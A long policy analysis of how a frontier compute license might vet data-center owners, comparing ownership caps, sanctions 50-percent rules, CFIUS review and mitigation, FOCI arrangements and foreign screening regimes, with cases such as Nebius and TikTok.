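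SecNumCloud's ownership caps are meant to protect data from foreign laws, especially American laws that can compel U.S. companies to hand over data stored abroad. A provider without the SecNumCloud label can still operate and sell to most customers, so the caps exclude a foreign-owned company only from some government business. A compute license with the same caps would shut that company out of the market completely.

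The 24% cap stops one foreign shareholder from becoming too powerful, and the 39% cap stops several from doing so together. The ban on vetoes addresses a risk that the caps cannot, since a shareholder with 5% and a veto over the budget may have more influence than one with 24% and ordinary votes.

Ownership rules are harder to apply to technology suppliers. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defense group Thales, runs a cloud service on Google's technology and received the SecNumCloud label in December 2025. S3NS depends on Google's software, so Google can influence it without owning many shares. The SecNumCloud standard addresses this partly through separate rules that keep non-EU suppliers from having technical access to customers' data.

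### Declaring foreign-adversary control

A law could single out a few hostile governments rather than cover all foreign owners, as some U.S. states do when they restrict Chinese ownership of land or facilities. At the federal level, the FCC's *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026) requires many license holders to declare whether a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs them.

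The rule uses the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries. According to the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026), these are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The rule treats a company as under adversary control if its headquarters or legal home is in one of those countries. The same applies to a citizen of one of those countries, wherever they live, unless they are also a U.S. citizen or permanent resident.

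Anyone in these categories who holds 10% or more of a license holder's votes or equity is generally presumed able to decide its important matters. A license holder that disagrees must still answer "yes", but it can try to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the shareholder has no such power. Smaller stakes can count if they come with a board seat, a special share, a contract or an informal understanding that gives real influence. A company that answers "yes" must name every holder of 5% or more and supply a diagram of its ownership.

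The FCC sorts licenses into three groups by risk. Holders of the most sensitive licenses must state whether they are under foreign adversary control, the second group files only if the answer is yes, and the third is exempt from the initial filing. A company in the first two groups that later comes under such control generally has 30 days to report it. If a filing is missing or false, the FCC normally gives the company 30 days to fix the problem. It can then order the company to explain within 15 days why it should keep its license, although broadcast and wireless licenses have their own revocation procedures.

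Marashlian (2026) explains in *FCC Finalizes Broad Foreign Adversary Control Reporting Rules For FCC Regulatees* that the order moves the FCC from checking owners when a deal comes up to tracking them continuously. The order is not a ban, but the FCC may begin revocation proceedings if it thinks an adversary's control poses an unacceptable risk. Marashlian also thinks the order could matter to data-center operators, since it reflects the FCC's interest in who owns the infrastructure that carries communications.

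The filing duty did not begin when the order took effect on June 9, 2026. *FCC Foreign Adversary Control Order Takes Effect June 9*, by the law firm Wiley, explained that the declarations had to wait for a budget-office review and a further announcement. In its June guide, the FCC still described the launch of the filing system as a future event.

### How sanctions reach a company through its owners

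A compute license would have to deal with sanctioned owners even if it set no general limit on foreign ownership. The U.S. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of blocked people and companies. Americans must freeze the property of anyone blocked and generally may not do business with them. Being blocked would hurt an operator more than losing its compute license, because without special permission it could not buy chips from Nvidia, borrow from an American bank or sell computing power to an American customer.

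Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company that is not on the list is also blocked if one or more blocked persons together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. OFAC adds up their stakes even if the owners are unrelated, so two blocked investors with 25% each are enough.

OFAC's 50 Percent Rule is based on ownership, not control. A blocked person who owns 49% of a company and picks its whole board does not trigger it. Americans may deal with such a company unless OFAC lists it by name, but OFAC urges caution because it may do so later and because the blocked person still can't sign contracts on the company's behalf.

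The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a similar rule for exports on September 30, 2025. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that need a license to receive certain American goods and technology. Previously, a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. According to BIS (2025), the Affiliates Rule closed that gap by automatically restricting any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that BIS modeled it on the Treasury's rule.

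According to Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ*, the rule adds together the stakes of owners on different lists. It passes restrictions down to subsidiaries but never up to parents. A large minority stake is a "red flag" that calls for more checks. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but can't find out how much, it must get a license before shipping. That last provision would be sensible to copy because it gives the customer a reason to disclose its ownership.

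The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal the White House made with China. Thomson Reuters' *BIS suspends 50 affiliate ownership rule one year* reports BIS's estimate that the pause would avoid about 245 license applications. This suggests the rule would have created a modest workload for the government, although some exporters would probably have dropped the customer instead of applying.

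Days before the one-year pause was due to end, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through January 10, 2027. As of December 2026, the rule is therefore still in the regulations but not in force, and it will take effect again in January unless BIS acts again. Kharon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signaled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China.

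Bright lines are therefore hard to lobby against, but governments can still bargain them away. A single company would struggle to win an exemption from the Affiliates Rule, yet the United States suspended the entire rule, for every country, as a result of trade talks with China. A limit in a statute would be harder to trade away than one in an agency's regulation, because Congress would have to vote to change it.

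The Affiliates Rule would also miss much of what a compute license is meant to cover. It concerns exports, so according to Kharon it does not apply to US-based companies, whoever owns them. If listed Chinese companies owned most of an operator in Malaysia, the rule would restrict its access to American chips. The same companies could own most of an operator in Texas without triggering the rule, although other laws might stop them.

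BIS used a different test in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a license requirement for chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to customers who are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. This test avoids arguments over whether a stake is 49% or 50%, but someone must still identify the ultimate parent.

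### The arithmetic of ownership chains

Investors often own operators through other companies, so the result of a percentage test depends heavily on how the law counts indirect ownership. Suppose a sanctioned person, X, owns 50% of company B, and B owns 50% of company C, the operator.

The simplest method is to multiply the ownership stakes, which gives X an economic share of 50% × 50%, or 25%, in C. If each company pays out all its profits, X gets 25 cents of every dollar C earns. The FCC uses this method for equity.

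The Treasury applies its ownership test afresh at each level. X owns 50% of B, so B is blocked. B, now a blocked person, owns 50% of C, so C is blocked too. The Treasury does not consider X's 25% economic share of C. Kharon describes the same "reset" in the Affiliates Rule.

To calculate voting interests, the FCC multiplies the percentages at each link in the ownership chain, but it counts any link of 50% or more, and any link that gives actual control, as 100%. The table below compares the results, assuming that votes match shares.

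| Chain from X to the operator | X's economic share | X's votes as the FCC counts them | Treasury's 50 percent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of B, which owns 50% of C | 25% | 100% | C is blocked |
| Four links of 50% each | 6.25% | 100% | Operator is blocked |
| 30% of B, which owns 70% of C | 21% | 30% | C is not blocked |
| 49% of B, which owns all of C | 49% | 49%, or 100% if X actually controls B | C is not blocked |

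Under the Treasury's rule, a 6.25% economic share can be enough to block an operator, while a 49% share is not. Equal shares can also give opposite results. If X, a sanctioned person, owns half of a company that owns half of C, X's economic share of C is 25% and C is blocked. If X instead owns 25% of each of two companies that each own half of C, X's share is still 25%, but C is not blocked because neither company is.

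Someone who controls every company in a chain can direct the one at the bottom, even if they receive little of its profit. Multiplying the ownership stakes along the chain is therefore a good measure of who benefits but a poor measure of who has control. Control matters more for a compute law meant to prevent model theft and the diversion of computing power, so such a law should not rely on multiplication alone. The FCC's voting method seems better than the Treasury's because it tracks minority stakes and covers a 49% shareholder who runs the company.

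A limit based on actual control is somewhat less certain, because someone must decide what counts as such control. Every method also relies on the shareholders on paper being the real owners, which they are not if they are nominees.

### Nebius and its founder's past sanctions

These tests can produce very different results for the same operator, as the AI cloud company Nebius illustrates. In September 2025 it signed a contract worth at least $17.4 billion to supply Microsoft with computing power from a data center in Vineland, New Jersey. Nebius is headquartered in Amsterdam and listed on Nasdaq. Until 2024 it was called Yandex N.V. and was the Dutch parent of Russia's largest search engine.

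The EU sanctioned Arkady Volozh, Yandex's co-founder and chief executive, in June 2022, saying that Yandex promoted Russian state media and hid content critical of the Kremlin. He resigned from his posts, and in August 2023 he publicly condemned the invasion of Ukraine as "barbaric." The EU dropped the sanctions in March 2024. That July, Yandex's Dutch parent company completed the sale of its Russian businesses to a group of Russian investors for about $5 billion. It kept several technology businesses outside Russia and about 1,300 staff, took the name Nebius, and made Volozh its chief executive.

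A rule based on current sanctions lists ignores past listings. Volozh is no longer on the EU's list, and the United States never listed him. The 21 months he spent under EU sanctions are a harder case. His family trust then had around 45% of the votes in Yandex N.V. but less than 9% of the capital, and a Treasury-style rule would not have blocked the company on either figure. The EU's rules also consider control, so his influence over the company mattered, and his resignation helped.

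A regulator applying a fit-and-proper test could still consider Volozh's old sanctions listing. It would ask what he did, how much say he had over the search results, and whether any of this suggests that he would deceive a compute regulator. Sanctions are a foreign-policy measure, not a conviction, and the EU's decision to lift them should count in his favor.

The separation from Russia probably matters more. The buyers paid partly by handing back shares in the Dutch company, which reduced Russian ownership of it. A regulator would also want to look for remaining loans, shared software, or any right of the old business to buy back in, none of which would show up in an ownership percentage.

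Foreign-ownership limits would lead to different results. A strict 25% cap on foreign ownership would keep Nebius out of New Jersey because it is Dutch, regardless of Volozh's character. A list of allied countries like the one for reactors would let it apply. The French caps could exclude it for having too many American shareholders. Under the FCC's adversary rule, the result might depend on Volozh's citizenship. If he had Russian citizenship and at least 10% of the votes, and was neither a U.S. citizen nor a U.S. permanent resident, the company would have to declare adversary control, even if he held a second citizenship elsewhere and despite his condemnation of the war.

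### Harmless money and control without shares

Critics of caps say they block harmless investment and miss people who have control but own few shares. Calvert Cliffs 3 is the natural example of the first problem. K&L Gates' *New Nuclear Regulations Expand Opportunities for Foreign Ownership and Investment* (2026) traces the project's cancellation, after its American partner left, to the ownership bar. But the partner left because of the cost of loan guarantees, so the project was already in trouble. The bar stopped EDF from continuing alone, and nobody knows whether EDF would have finished the reactor.

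The regulators' own actions are better evidence. In 2015 the FCC proposed simpler approvals for foreign investment in broadcasting because the industry increasingly needed capital. The NRC expects its exemption for allies to bring in more foreign investment. Neither agency had to abandon its ownership rules to make room for that investment. A compute law could exempt allies from the start and apply flat prohibitions only to foreign adversaries and sanctioned persons, which would keep out much less of the capital that operators could use.

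The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that a cap on shares leaves an investor free to lend. A foreign fund that could buy only 20% of an operator might lend the operator most of the money for its chips. The loan would bring in the capital that the cap seemed to exclude, but its terms could also give the fund much of the influence that the cap was meant to prevent.

OFAC has dealt with control below 50% through negotiation. In 2018 it sanctioned the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska and En+, the energy and aluminum group he controlled. To get En+ off the list, he cut his stake from about 70% to just under 45%. OFAC also required a board with an independent majority and limited him to voting no more than 35% of the shares. It could demand these terms because it had listed En+ by name. If the company had been blocked only by the 50 percent rule, cutting his stake below 50% would formally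 have been enough to unblock it.

Adding control to the legal test can make it unclear which companies are covered. British sanctions apply to companies that a listed person controls, even without a majority of shares. In 2023 the English Court of Appeal remarked that this rule, read literally, might mean that President Putin controls every company in Russia. The British government disagreed and issued guidance, and judges have since read the test more narrowly. For several months, though, banks and law firms had good reason to be unsure which Russian companies they could deal with.

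A compute law could refuse any owner above a set percentage and presume that a smaller stake, a large loan or a veto gives its holder control unless the holder proves otherwise. The FCC already treats 10% stakes held by foreign adversaries this way. This approach would catch more of the people who have control, but officials would again have to judge every investor below the limit case by case.

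## The case for reviewing each investment and attaching conditions

Even under a percentage limit, officials would have to judge many investors case by case, so a government could drop the limit and review every significant investment on its facts. The reviewer would consider the investor, the facility and the rights attached to the stake together, because none of these is enough on its own to decide whether an investment is acceptable.

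Suppose a friendly state's fund buys 30% of the company that owns the building at a frontier compute facility, with no board seat and no right to enter the computer halls. Or suppose it buys 5% of the operator instead, under a contract that lets the fund's engineers work on site. A 25% cap on foreign stakes would block the first deal and allow the second, even though the engineers are much better placed to help steal a model. A fit-and-proper test would treat the two deals alike because the buyer is the same. An official who read both contracts could approve the building stake unconditionally and approve the operator stake on the condition that the fund's engineers do not work on site.

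Conditions also matter because frontier facilities cost tens of billions of dollars. A government that can only approve or reject an investment will turn away some useful capital, or accept some dangerous deals to get the money. In *算力即控制权*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) quotes the lawyer Ninette Dodoo as saying that regulators now ask what an investment would give the foreign buyer, as well as who the buyer is.

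### Which data-center deals CFIUS can review

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, a committee of nine U.S. departments and offices. CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a U.S. business. Its regulations set no minimum ownership percentage for control, and they count board seats, special shares and contracts as possible sources of control. A foreign purchase of an existing data-center operator clearly qualifies for review.

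CFIUS can review a smaller stake only if the business is sensitive and the investor gets more than a financial return, such as a board or observer seat, non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* lists three ways for a data-center business to count as sensitive. It can be located where a submarine cable comes ashore, develop critical technologies such as export-controlled computing hardware or AI systems, or hold sensitive personal data on U.S. citizens.

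None of these was designed for frontier compute. A company that trains its own models would probably qualify as a developer of critical technology. But a company that only runs Nvidia's chips for other people uses a controlled technology without developing it. If it also holds no sensitive personal data, a foreign investor might be able to take a minority stake and a board seat outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. Congress could fix this easily by adding frontier facilities to the list of sensitive infrastructure.

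CFIUS can also review purchases and leases of land near listed military sites or in certain ports, even if the land is empty. The distance limit is a mile for many bases and up to 100 miles for some. President Biden used this power in 2024 against MineOne, a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mine near a missile base. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers to check the location and the business separately, since either can bring a project under review.

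### From filing to decision

Most filings are voluntary. They are mandatory for some investments in critical technology and for some state-backed investors. The rule for state-backed investors broadly applies when a foreign government owns at least 49% of an investor that is buying at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business. Failing to make a mandatory filing can cost $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater, according to ArentFox Schiff.

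Investors file voluntarily because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbor," meaning CFIUS will not reopen it unless someone gave false information or seriously broke an agreement. CFIUS can review an uncleared deal years after it closes.

The parties can file either a declaration or a notice. A declaration is a short form, and CFIUS has 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review, or tell the parties that it cannot decide from the information given. A notice is much longer. CFIUS has 45 days to review it and can then investigate for another 45, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. If CFIUS refers the deal to the President, he has 15 days to decide, so the statutory maximum is 120 days.

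The process often takes longer in practice. The parties usually submit a draft first, and the deadlines are paused during a government shutdown. If time runs out during negotiations, the parties can withdraw the notice with CFIUS's permission and file again, which restarts the timeline.

CFIUS analyzes risk in three parts. The threat is the investor's intention and ability to do harm, which the intelligence agencies help to assess. The vulnerability is any weakness in the business that the investor could exploit, and the consequence is the damage to national security if that happened. In a frontier facility, the threat might be a fund that takes orders from its government. The vulnerability might be a shared maintenance system that reaches every customer's machines, and the consequence might be the loss of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The reviewing government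 can do little about a foreign fund's intentions, so most conditions address the vulnerability.

CFIUS can clear a deal, clear it with conditions, or refer it to the President, who can block it or order the buyer to sell. On January 2, 2026, President Trump blocked HieFo's $2.9 million purchase of a chip business from EMCORE, although the sale had closed in 2024. The business made components for data-center networks, and the case shows that even a small deal can be blocked.

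Courts cannot review the President's judgment that a deal threatens national security, but they can review the procedure used to reach it. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms, and in 2014 a federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel shows how much the outcome of a review can depend on who decides. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed it that June, on conditions that included a special share giving the government a veto over some company decisions. Supporters of case-by-case review can argue that the conditions allowed a large investment from an ally to go ahead. But the buyer, the steelmaker and the statute were the same both times, and a company planning a data center could not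 have predicted either result from the law.

### Facilities built from scratch

A foreign company can set up an American subsidiary, buy an empty field far from any listed military base and build a data center there without acquiring a U.S. business. CFIUS generally cannot review such a project, which lawyers call a greenfield investment. The company could buy its chips inside the United States, where it would not normally need an export license, and open a frontier facility without any federal review of its owners.

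Real projects are often less clear-cut. A developer may sell a site together with its power contract, permits and staff, and that package can amount to a business. A joint venture can also come under review if the American partner contributes an existing business. So the government's power to examine an owner may depend on whether the owner took over a half-finished project or started its own, a difference that has very little to do with security.

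The Trump administration's America First Investment Policy, a presidential memorandum of February 2025, promised to strengthen CFIUS's authority over greenfield investments by foreign adversaries, especially in AI. This would probably require Congress to amend the statute. No other federal rule fills the gap. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) found that there was no comprehensive U.S. framework for data centers as of June, and that the Commerce Department had not issued the draft supply-chain rules for them that it once said it was developing.

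A Florida law that took effect in July 2026 bars electric utilities from knowingly supplying power to large facilities owned or controlled by companies tied to certain foreign countries. The law presumes control at 25% of the votes or profits. Because it applies to the power supply rather than to a purchase, it covers both new and existing buildings.

A federal compute license would work similarly. The operator would need it to run the machines, so the regulator would see the owners of every frontier facility, whether they had bought or built it. The regulator could borrow CFIUS's risk analysis and start from CFIUS's findings on any deal it had already reviewed.

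A license that expires, or that the regulator can amend for security reasons, would also allow the government to review an investment again after approving it. CFIUS's safe harbor gives investors certainty, but it prevents a second review even if the investor's home government becomes hostile five years later. Investors would have less certainty under such a license, so the law should limit the grounds for reopening a case.

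### What conditions take away from an owner

CFIUS published a list of the conditions it used in 2025. Some restricted information, for example by limiting the technical data an investor could receive or requiring separate computer networks. Others barred certain staff from certain jobs or required approval before foreign nationals visited. Some investors had to get permission before increasing their stake. CFIUS also required companies to appoint government-approved security officers and pay for independent audits.

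At a compute facility, the most useful conditions would probably deny the investor access to customer records, administrator accounts and the computer halls. They could also require the operator to tell the regulator about any request for such access, including an informal one. The investor would keep its profits and ordinary voting rights.

For stronger measures, a regulator could borrow from the rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which the Defense Department uses for companies that do classified work. The rules have five main instruments, which take progressively more control from the owner.

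| Instrument | When the government uses it | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has a minority stake and no right to a board seat | Access to classified information |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a board seat but not control | The same access, plus private dealings with the company, because approved U.S. directors oversee security |
| Special security agreement | The owner has control | Its board majority, because approved outside directors must outnumber its own |
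| Proxy agreement | The owner has control and the work is especially sensitive | Nearly all its votes, which approved U.S. citizens exercise independently |
| Voting trust | The same situation as a proxy agreement | Its votes and legal title to the shares, both of which pass to trustees |

Even under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the owner receives the profits and usually keeps a say in a few major decisions, such as selling the company, merging it or filing for bankruptcy. Under a special security agreement, the owner also keeps directors on the board, but with some exceptions for close allies, the company needs a further government finding before it can work with the most secret information. The British defense group BAE Systems runs its American business under a special security agreement.

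A proxy agreement would suit a foreign-owned operator whose parent contributes only money. The parent could not replace a security chief who refused it access, because it would no longer choose the board. The agreement would be a poor fit for a foreign cloud company that wanted to run its American and foreign data centers as one network with the same engineers, and such a company might well decide not to invest. The agreement would also offer little protection against a parent that supplied the operating software, because the parent could insert a hidden flaw without any votes.

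The two American systems overlap because a foreign takeover of a defense contractor can require both CFIUS clearance and a FOCI instrument. In August 2025, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to look for blind spots between them. A compute law that used both kinds of condition should make one agency responsible for checking every condition.

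### CFIUS's record

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, including 140 declarations and 207 notices. It cleared 67% of all deals within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting the shutdown. It investigated 114 of the notices. Half of the cases that closed after an investigation took 91 days or more, including the initial review.

CFIUS attaches conditions less often than its reputation suggests. It cleared 15 notices with a mitigation agreement, or 7% of the total. The commonly quoted figure of 12% also includes temporary measures, abandoned deals and two deals that the President stopped. Both percentages are a little low, because CFIUS counts a refiled notice twice. Parties refiled 37 notices within the year, so there were at most 170 separate deals. CFIUS cleared about 9% of those with an agreement.

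Parties withdrew 61 notices, usually to get more time to consider CFIUS's terms, and refiled 51. They abandoned ten deals, seven because CFIUS saw no way to remove the risk or because they would not accept its conditions. The shutdown probably inflated the number of withdrawals, as Clifford Chance (2026) points out. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) emphasizes the bad outcomes, including four presidential decisions in 2024 and 2025, compared with only five in the previous eight years.

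Readers can learn little about data centers from these figures. Over three years, CFIUS received 12 notices and three declarations about American companies in its category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. CFIUS probably counts some data-center landlords under real estate instead. Nobody outside government can tell how many of these deals involved frontier-scale computing, or what conditions CFIUS imposed.

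### How well agencies monitor the agreements

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits during the year, enough to visit each company about once every six years. The 2024 total of 79 visits was unusually high, since MLex (2026) puts the five-year average at 47.

Site visits are only one part of monitoring. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) examined 19 agreements and found that 17 required the company to appoint compliance staff, 16 allowed government inspections and eight required an outside auditor or monitor. Although the sample was too small to represent all agreements, it suggests that CFIUS relies heavily on people the company pays, whose appointment the government can usually veto.

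GAO found that the number of active agreements had roughly quadrupled in a decade. Officials from three of the five agencies it studied said they did not have enough resources. Agreements about data security, which a compute facility would need, were among the most demanding to monitor. Defense officials said agencies often had a fixed period to review a company's proposed security staff or policies, and could lose the chance to object if they missed the deadline.

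Enforcement was slower still, because every member of CFIUS had to agree before it could impose a fine, and it had no written procedure for resolving disagreements. Officials told GAO that this had delayed responses to violations. By April 2025, according to GAO, the Treasury had drafted a procedure but the committee had not adopted it. The Treasury had by then settled a procedure for ending outdated agreements, which CFIUS will now consider doing every two years.

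CFIUS's largest known fine was $60 million, paid by T-Mobile, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The phone company, whose biggest shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a security agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that in 2020 and 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data and did not report some incidents promptly, which delayed the government's investigation. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger.

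That fine was much larger than CFIUS's two earlier published fines, of $1 million and $750,000, but it was less than a thousandth of T-Mobile's annual revenue. The case shows that an agreement can give the government a legal remedy even when the foreign owner is from an allied country and nobody has accused it of spying. But CFIUS announced the fine in 2024, three years after the last violations. If the lost data had been a model's weights, any thief would have had plenty of time to use them.

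### TikTok, where conditions were not enough

In 2017 the Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a Shanghai-based video app with many American users, without notifying CFIUS. It later merged the app into TikTok. CFIUS reviewed the purchase afterwards, and in 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's U.S. business. ByteDance challenged the order in court and then spent more than two years negotiating an agreement that would let it keep the business.

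ByteDance's August 2022 proposal was far stricter than an ordinary mitigation agreement. A separate American subsidiary, with a board subject to government approval, would have managed U.S. users' data. Oracle would have stored the data and inspected TikTok's source code, and the government could have shut the service down if ByteDance broke certain terms.

The government decided that this was not enough. It told the courts that the source code had about two billion lines, that Oracle expected a review to take three years, and that ByteDance could keep changing the code in the meantime. It also did not trust ByteDance to comply, and doubted that anyone would notice violations. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring a sale, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A year later, ByteDance transferred TikTok's U.S. operations to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%,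 the most the law allowed a Chinese owner.

A frontier facility would raise the same problem if its owner also wrote the software that runs the machines. Inspectors would have to understand a very large, constantly changing system that the owner knew better than they did. If the owner supplied only money, they would mostly have to check who had accounts, badges and board seats, which is much easier. So conditions may be enough for a financial investor but not for a technology supplier from the same country. DLA Piper (2026) says more generally that some risks are too fundamental or too hard to monitor for an agreement to resolve.

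### The America First policy and the fast track

The 2025 America First Investment Policy states that the government will stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversaries. Under the policy, mitigation should generally consist of concrete steps that a company can finish by a set date.

CFIUS had already begun to use fewer mitigation agreements before the policy existed. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) calculates that CFIUS cleared about 14% of notices with mitigation in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 8% in 2024. Dechert therefore doesn't credit the policy with the decline.

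The preference for finite steps fits some compute risks, since an operator can replace a supplier's equipment or buy out a shareholder by a deadline. But a duty to keep an investor away from model weights has to last as long as the operator has both the investor and the weights. If the government refuses to supervise such duties, it will have to reject more investors from adversary countries or let them in without adequate protection. The policy's general hostility to Chinese investment in sensitive technology suggests that the government would reject them.

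The policy promised allies a fast track. The Treasury announced a Known Investor Program in May 2025 and has since run a pilot. Frequent investors give CFIUS information about themselves in advance, so it can concentrate on the deal when they file. *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*, from Hughes Hubbard, describes the proposed entry criteria: a history of dealing with CFIUS, a clean compliance record, and few ties to adversary countries through owners, managers, staff or suppliers.

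HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) explains that the program is voluntary and does not guarantee approval. The full version had not opened by September 2026, when Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026) reported that a Treasury official expected it in 2027.

A compute regulator could usefully copy the idea, since the same few funds and cloud companies would probably appear in many applications. Checking them once would take less work than starting over each time. But the regulator would still have to examine the rights in each deal, and an investor's owners can change. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a German drug company that tried to buy another German company with operations in the United States. CFIUS raised concerns because a Chinese investment firm owned the buyer.

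### How other countries screen data centers

Several countries use a fixed threshold to decide which data-center deals need a filing, then judge each deal on its facts. This makes it clear who has to file without deciding the result in advance.

| Country | Data centers covered | Stake that triggers a filing | Investors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 50 megawatts or more | 30% of the votes, or similar control | All, including Dutch |
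| Germany | 3.5 megawatts or more | 10% of the votes | Those from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association |
| United Kingdom | Those serving certain public bodies | More than 25% of shares or votes | All, including British |
| Japan | Companies in designated data-processing sectors | 1% of a listed company | Foreign, with exemptions for some passive investors |

The Dutch threshold comes from a 2020 law on control of telecommunications companies, and the German one from rules on critical infrastructure that the foreign-trade ordinance incorporates. Neither was meant to identify frontier AI. Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts for 400,000 chips is three kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overhead. At that rate, a site at the Dutch threshold of 50 megawatts could hold about 17,000 chips, and one at the German threshold of 3.5 megawatts about 1,200. The German rule therefore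 covers many facilities far too small to train a frontier model. That may be sensible for protecting hospitals' data, but it would overload a compute regulator.

Britain's mandatory rule covers few data centers because coverage depends on who the customer is. 高 reports that the government plans to extend the rule to all data centers run by third parties within a year or two. Ministers can already call in other deals that raise security concerns, including purchases of land and equipment, up to five years after closing. Japan amended its foreign-exchange law in May 2026 to tighten its rules on indirect acquisitions, and plans a committee of several ministries similar to CFIUS.

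Japan also comes closest to closing the greenfield gap, because a foreign company may have to file before it founds a subsidiary in a designated sector. In the EU, a lawyer told 高 that new construction used to look like the low-risk option, but investors can no longer assume this for data centers and AI. The Netherlands has restricted new data centers above 70 megawatts since 2022, but because of land and electricity use, so the restriction applies regardless of who owns them.

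### Secret agreements and weak monitoring

Critics can fairly object that the public has to take CFIUS's agreements on trust. The law generally forbids CFIUS to reveal even that a company has filed. An AI company renting computers from a foreign-owned operator may not know what the operator promised the government, and researchers cannot compare the conditions that worked with those that failed.

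Some secrecy is necessary, since companies would disclose less if their rivals could read the disclosures, and a published security plan could help a thief. But a regulator could publish the conditions and keep the technical details confidential. American telecoms law already works roughly this way. Foreign-owned phone companies make security commitments to get their licenses, and the FCC puts those commitments on the public record. It relied partly on broken commitments when it revoked China Telecom Americas' authorization in 2021. A compute license could list its ownership conditions, so customers would know what to expect and could report violations.

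The more serious objection is that monitoring is weak, and CFIUS's own figures support it. But CFIUS monitors more than 200 agreements across many industries, through agencies with other work to do. A compute regulator would oversee perhaps a few dozen facilities, and would need to inspect them anyway to check their security and records. If it oversaw 40 facilities and made as many visits as CFIUS did in 2025, it could visit each one every year. It could charge operators for the cost, as New York does with AI developers under its disclosure scheme.

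A single regulator would also not need nine agencies to agree on a fine. It could immediately suspend an investor's voting rights or access while it investigated, and leave the machines running for customers. Suspension would probably deter a large investor more than a fine the size of T-Mobile's.

A regulator cannot check some conditions, however many inspectors it has. It can verify that an investor has no board seat, administrator account or staff on site, but not that a foreign parent never makes an informal request by telephone or that a software supplier has hidden nothing in two billion lines of code. The regulator should refuse the license if the safety of a deal depends on promises it cannot verify from an owner the government does not trust.

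## The case against vetting owners

Opponents of vetting want a license to govern the chips, the security of the site and the uses of the machines rather than the shareholders, because a regulator can check locks, access logs and administrator accounts but can't inspect a shareholder's intentions. Suppose a license bars anyone from copying a model's weights off the site unless two named people approve. That rule binds the operator whether its owner is a foreign fund or a domestic investor, and it still applies after the owner sells. The regulator doesn't have to trace a fund's investors through four holding companies or guess what a friendly government will want in five years.

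### The program for data centers abroad

The United States already has a program that works largely this way. Suppliers need an export license to send advanced AI chips to many countries. Under the Data Center Validated End User program, the Bureau of Industry and Security approves an operator in advance, and suppliers can then ship to its approved sites without a new license each time. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments reviews the applications. The rule that created the program (Federal Register, 2024) took effect on October 2, 2024.

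Most of the application concerns the data center itself. The operator must describe the physical and digital security of each site, its controls on staff access, and its plan for detecting and reporting breaches. It must say how much computing power each use requires and how it will keep Chinese equipment out. It must also list its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevents it.

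The program also screens by location, excluding countries under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China, and letting an approved operator use the chips only at its own approved sites. The committee also considers whether the host government has assured the United States that the technology will be safe and secure.

After approval, the operator reports every six months on how many chips it has, how it uses them, and how much each customer uses them. It must let American officials inspect the site. BIS can add conditions, such as keeping out anyone who works for a company on the Entity List or limiting the computing power that certain customers can buy. It can also suspend or revoke the approval.

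A domestic license could copy most of this. But the program also requires applicants to give an overview of their structure and ownership, including subsidiaries, joint ventures and any ties to governments or armed forces, and to report any material change promptly. The rule sets no cap on foreign shareholders and doesn't specify how much weight ownership carries, so an applicant with a state-owned investor can't tell from the text whether that investor will be a problem.

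Supporters of vetting can reasonably ask why BIS wanted this information if security duties were enough. One answer is that BIS expected only about ten applications, so asking took little effort. A better answer is that the same duty may work less well under some owners than others. Guarding model weights costs every owner about the same, but a government that wants the weights has more to gain from weak security than a pension fund does. If that government also helps choose the managers, the regulator has good reason to inspect more often, and it can't do so without knowing who the owners are.

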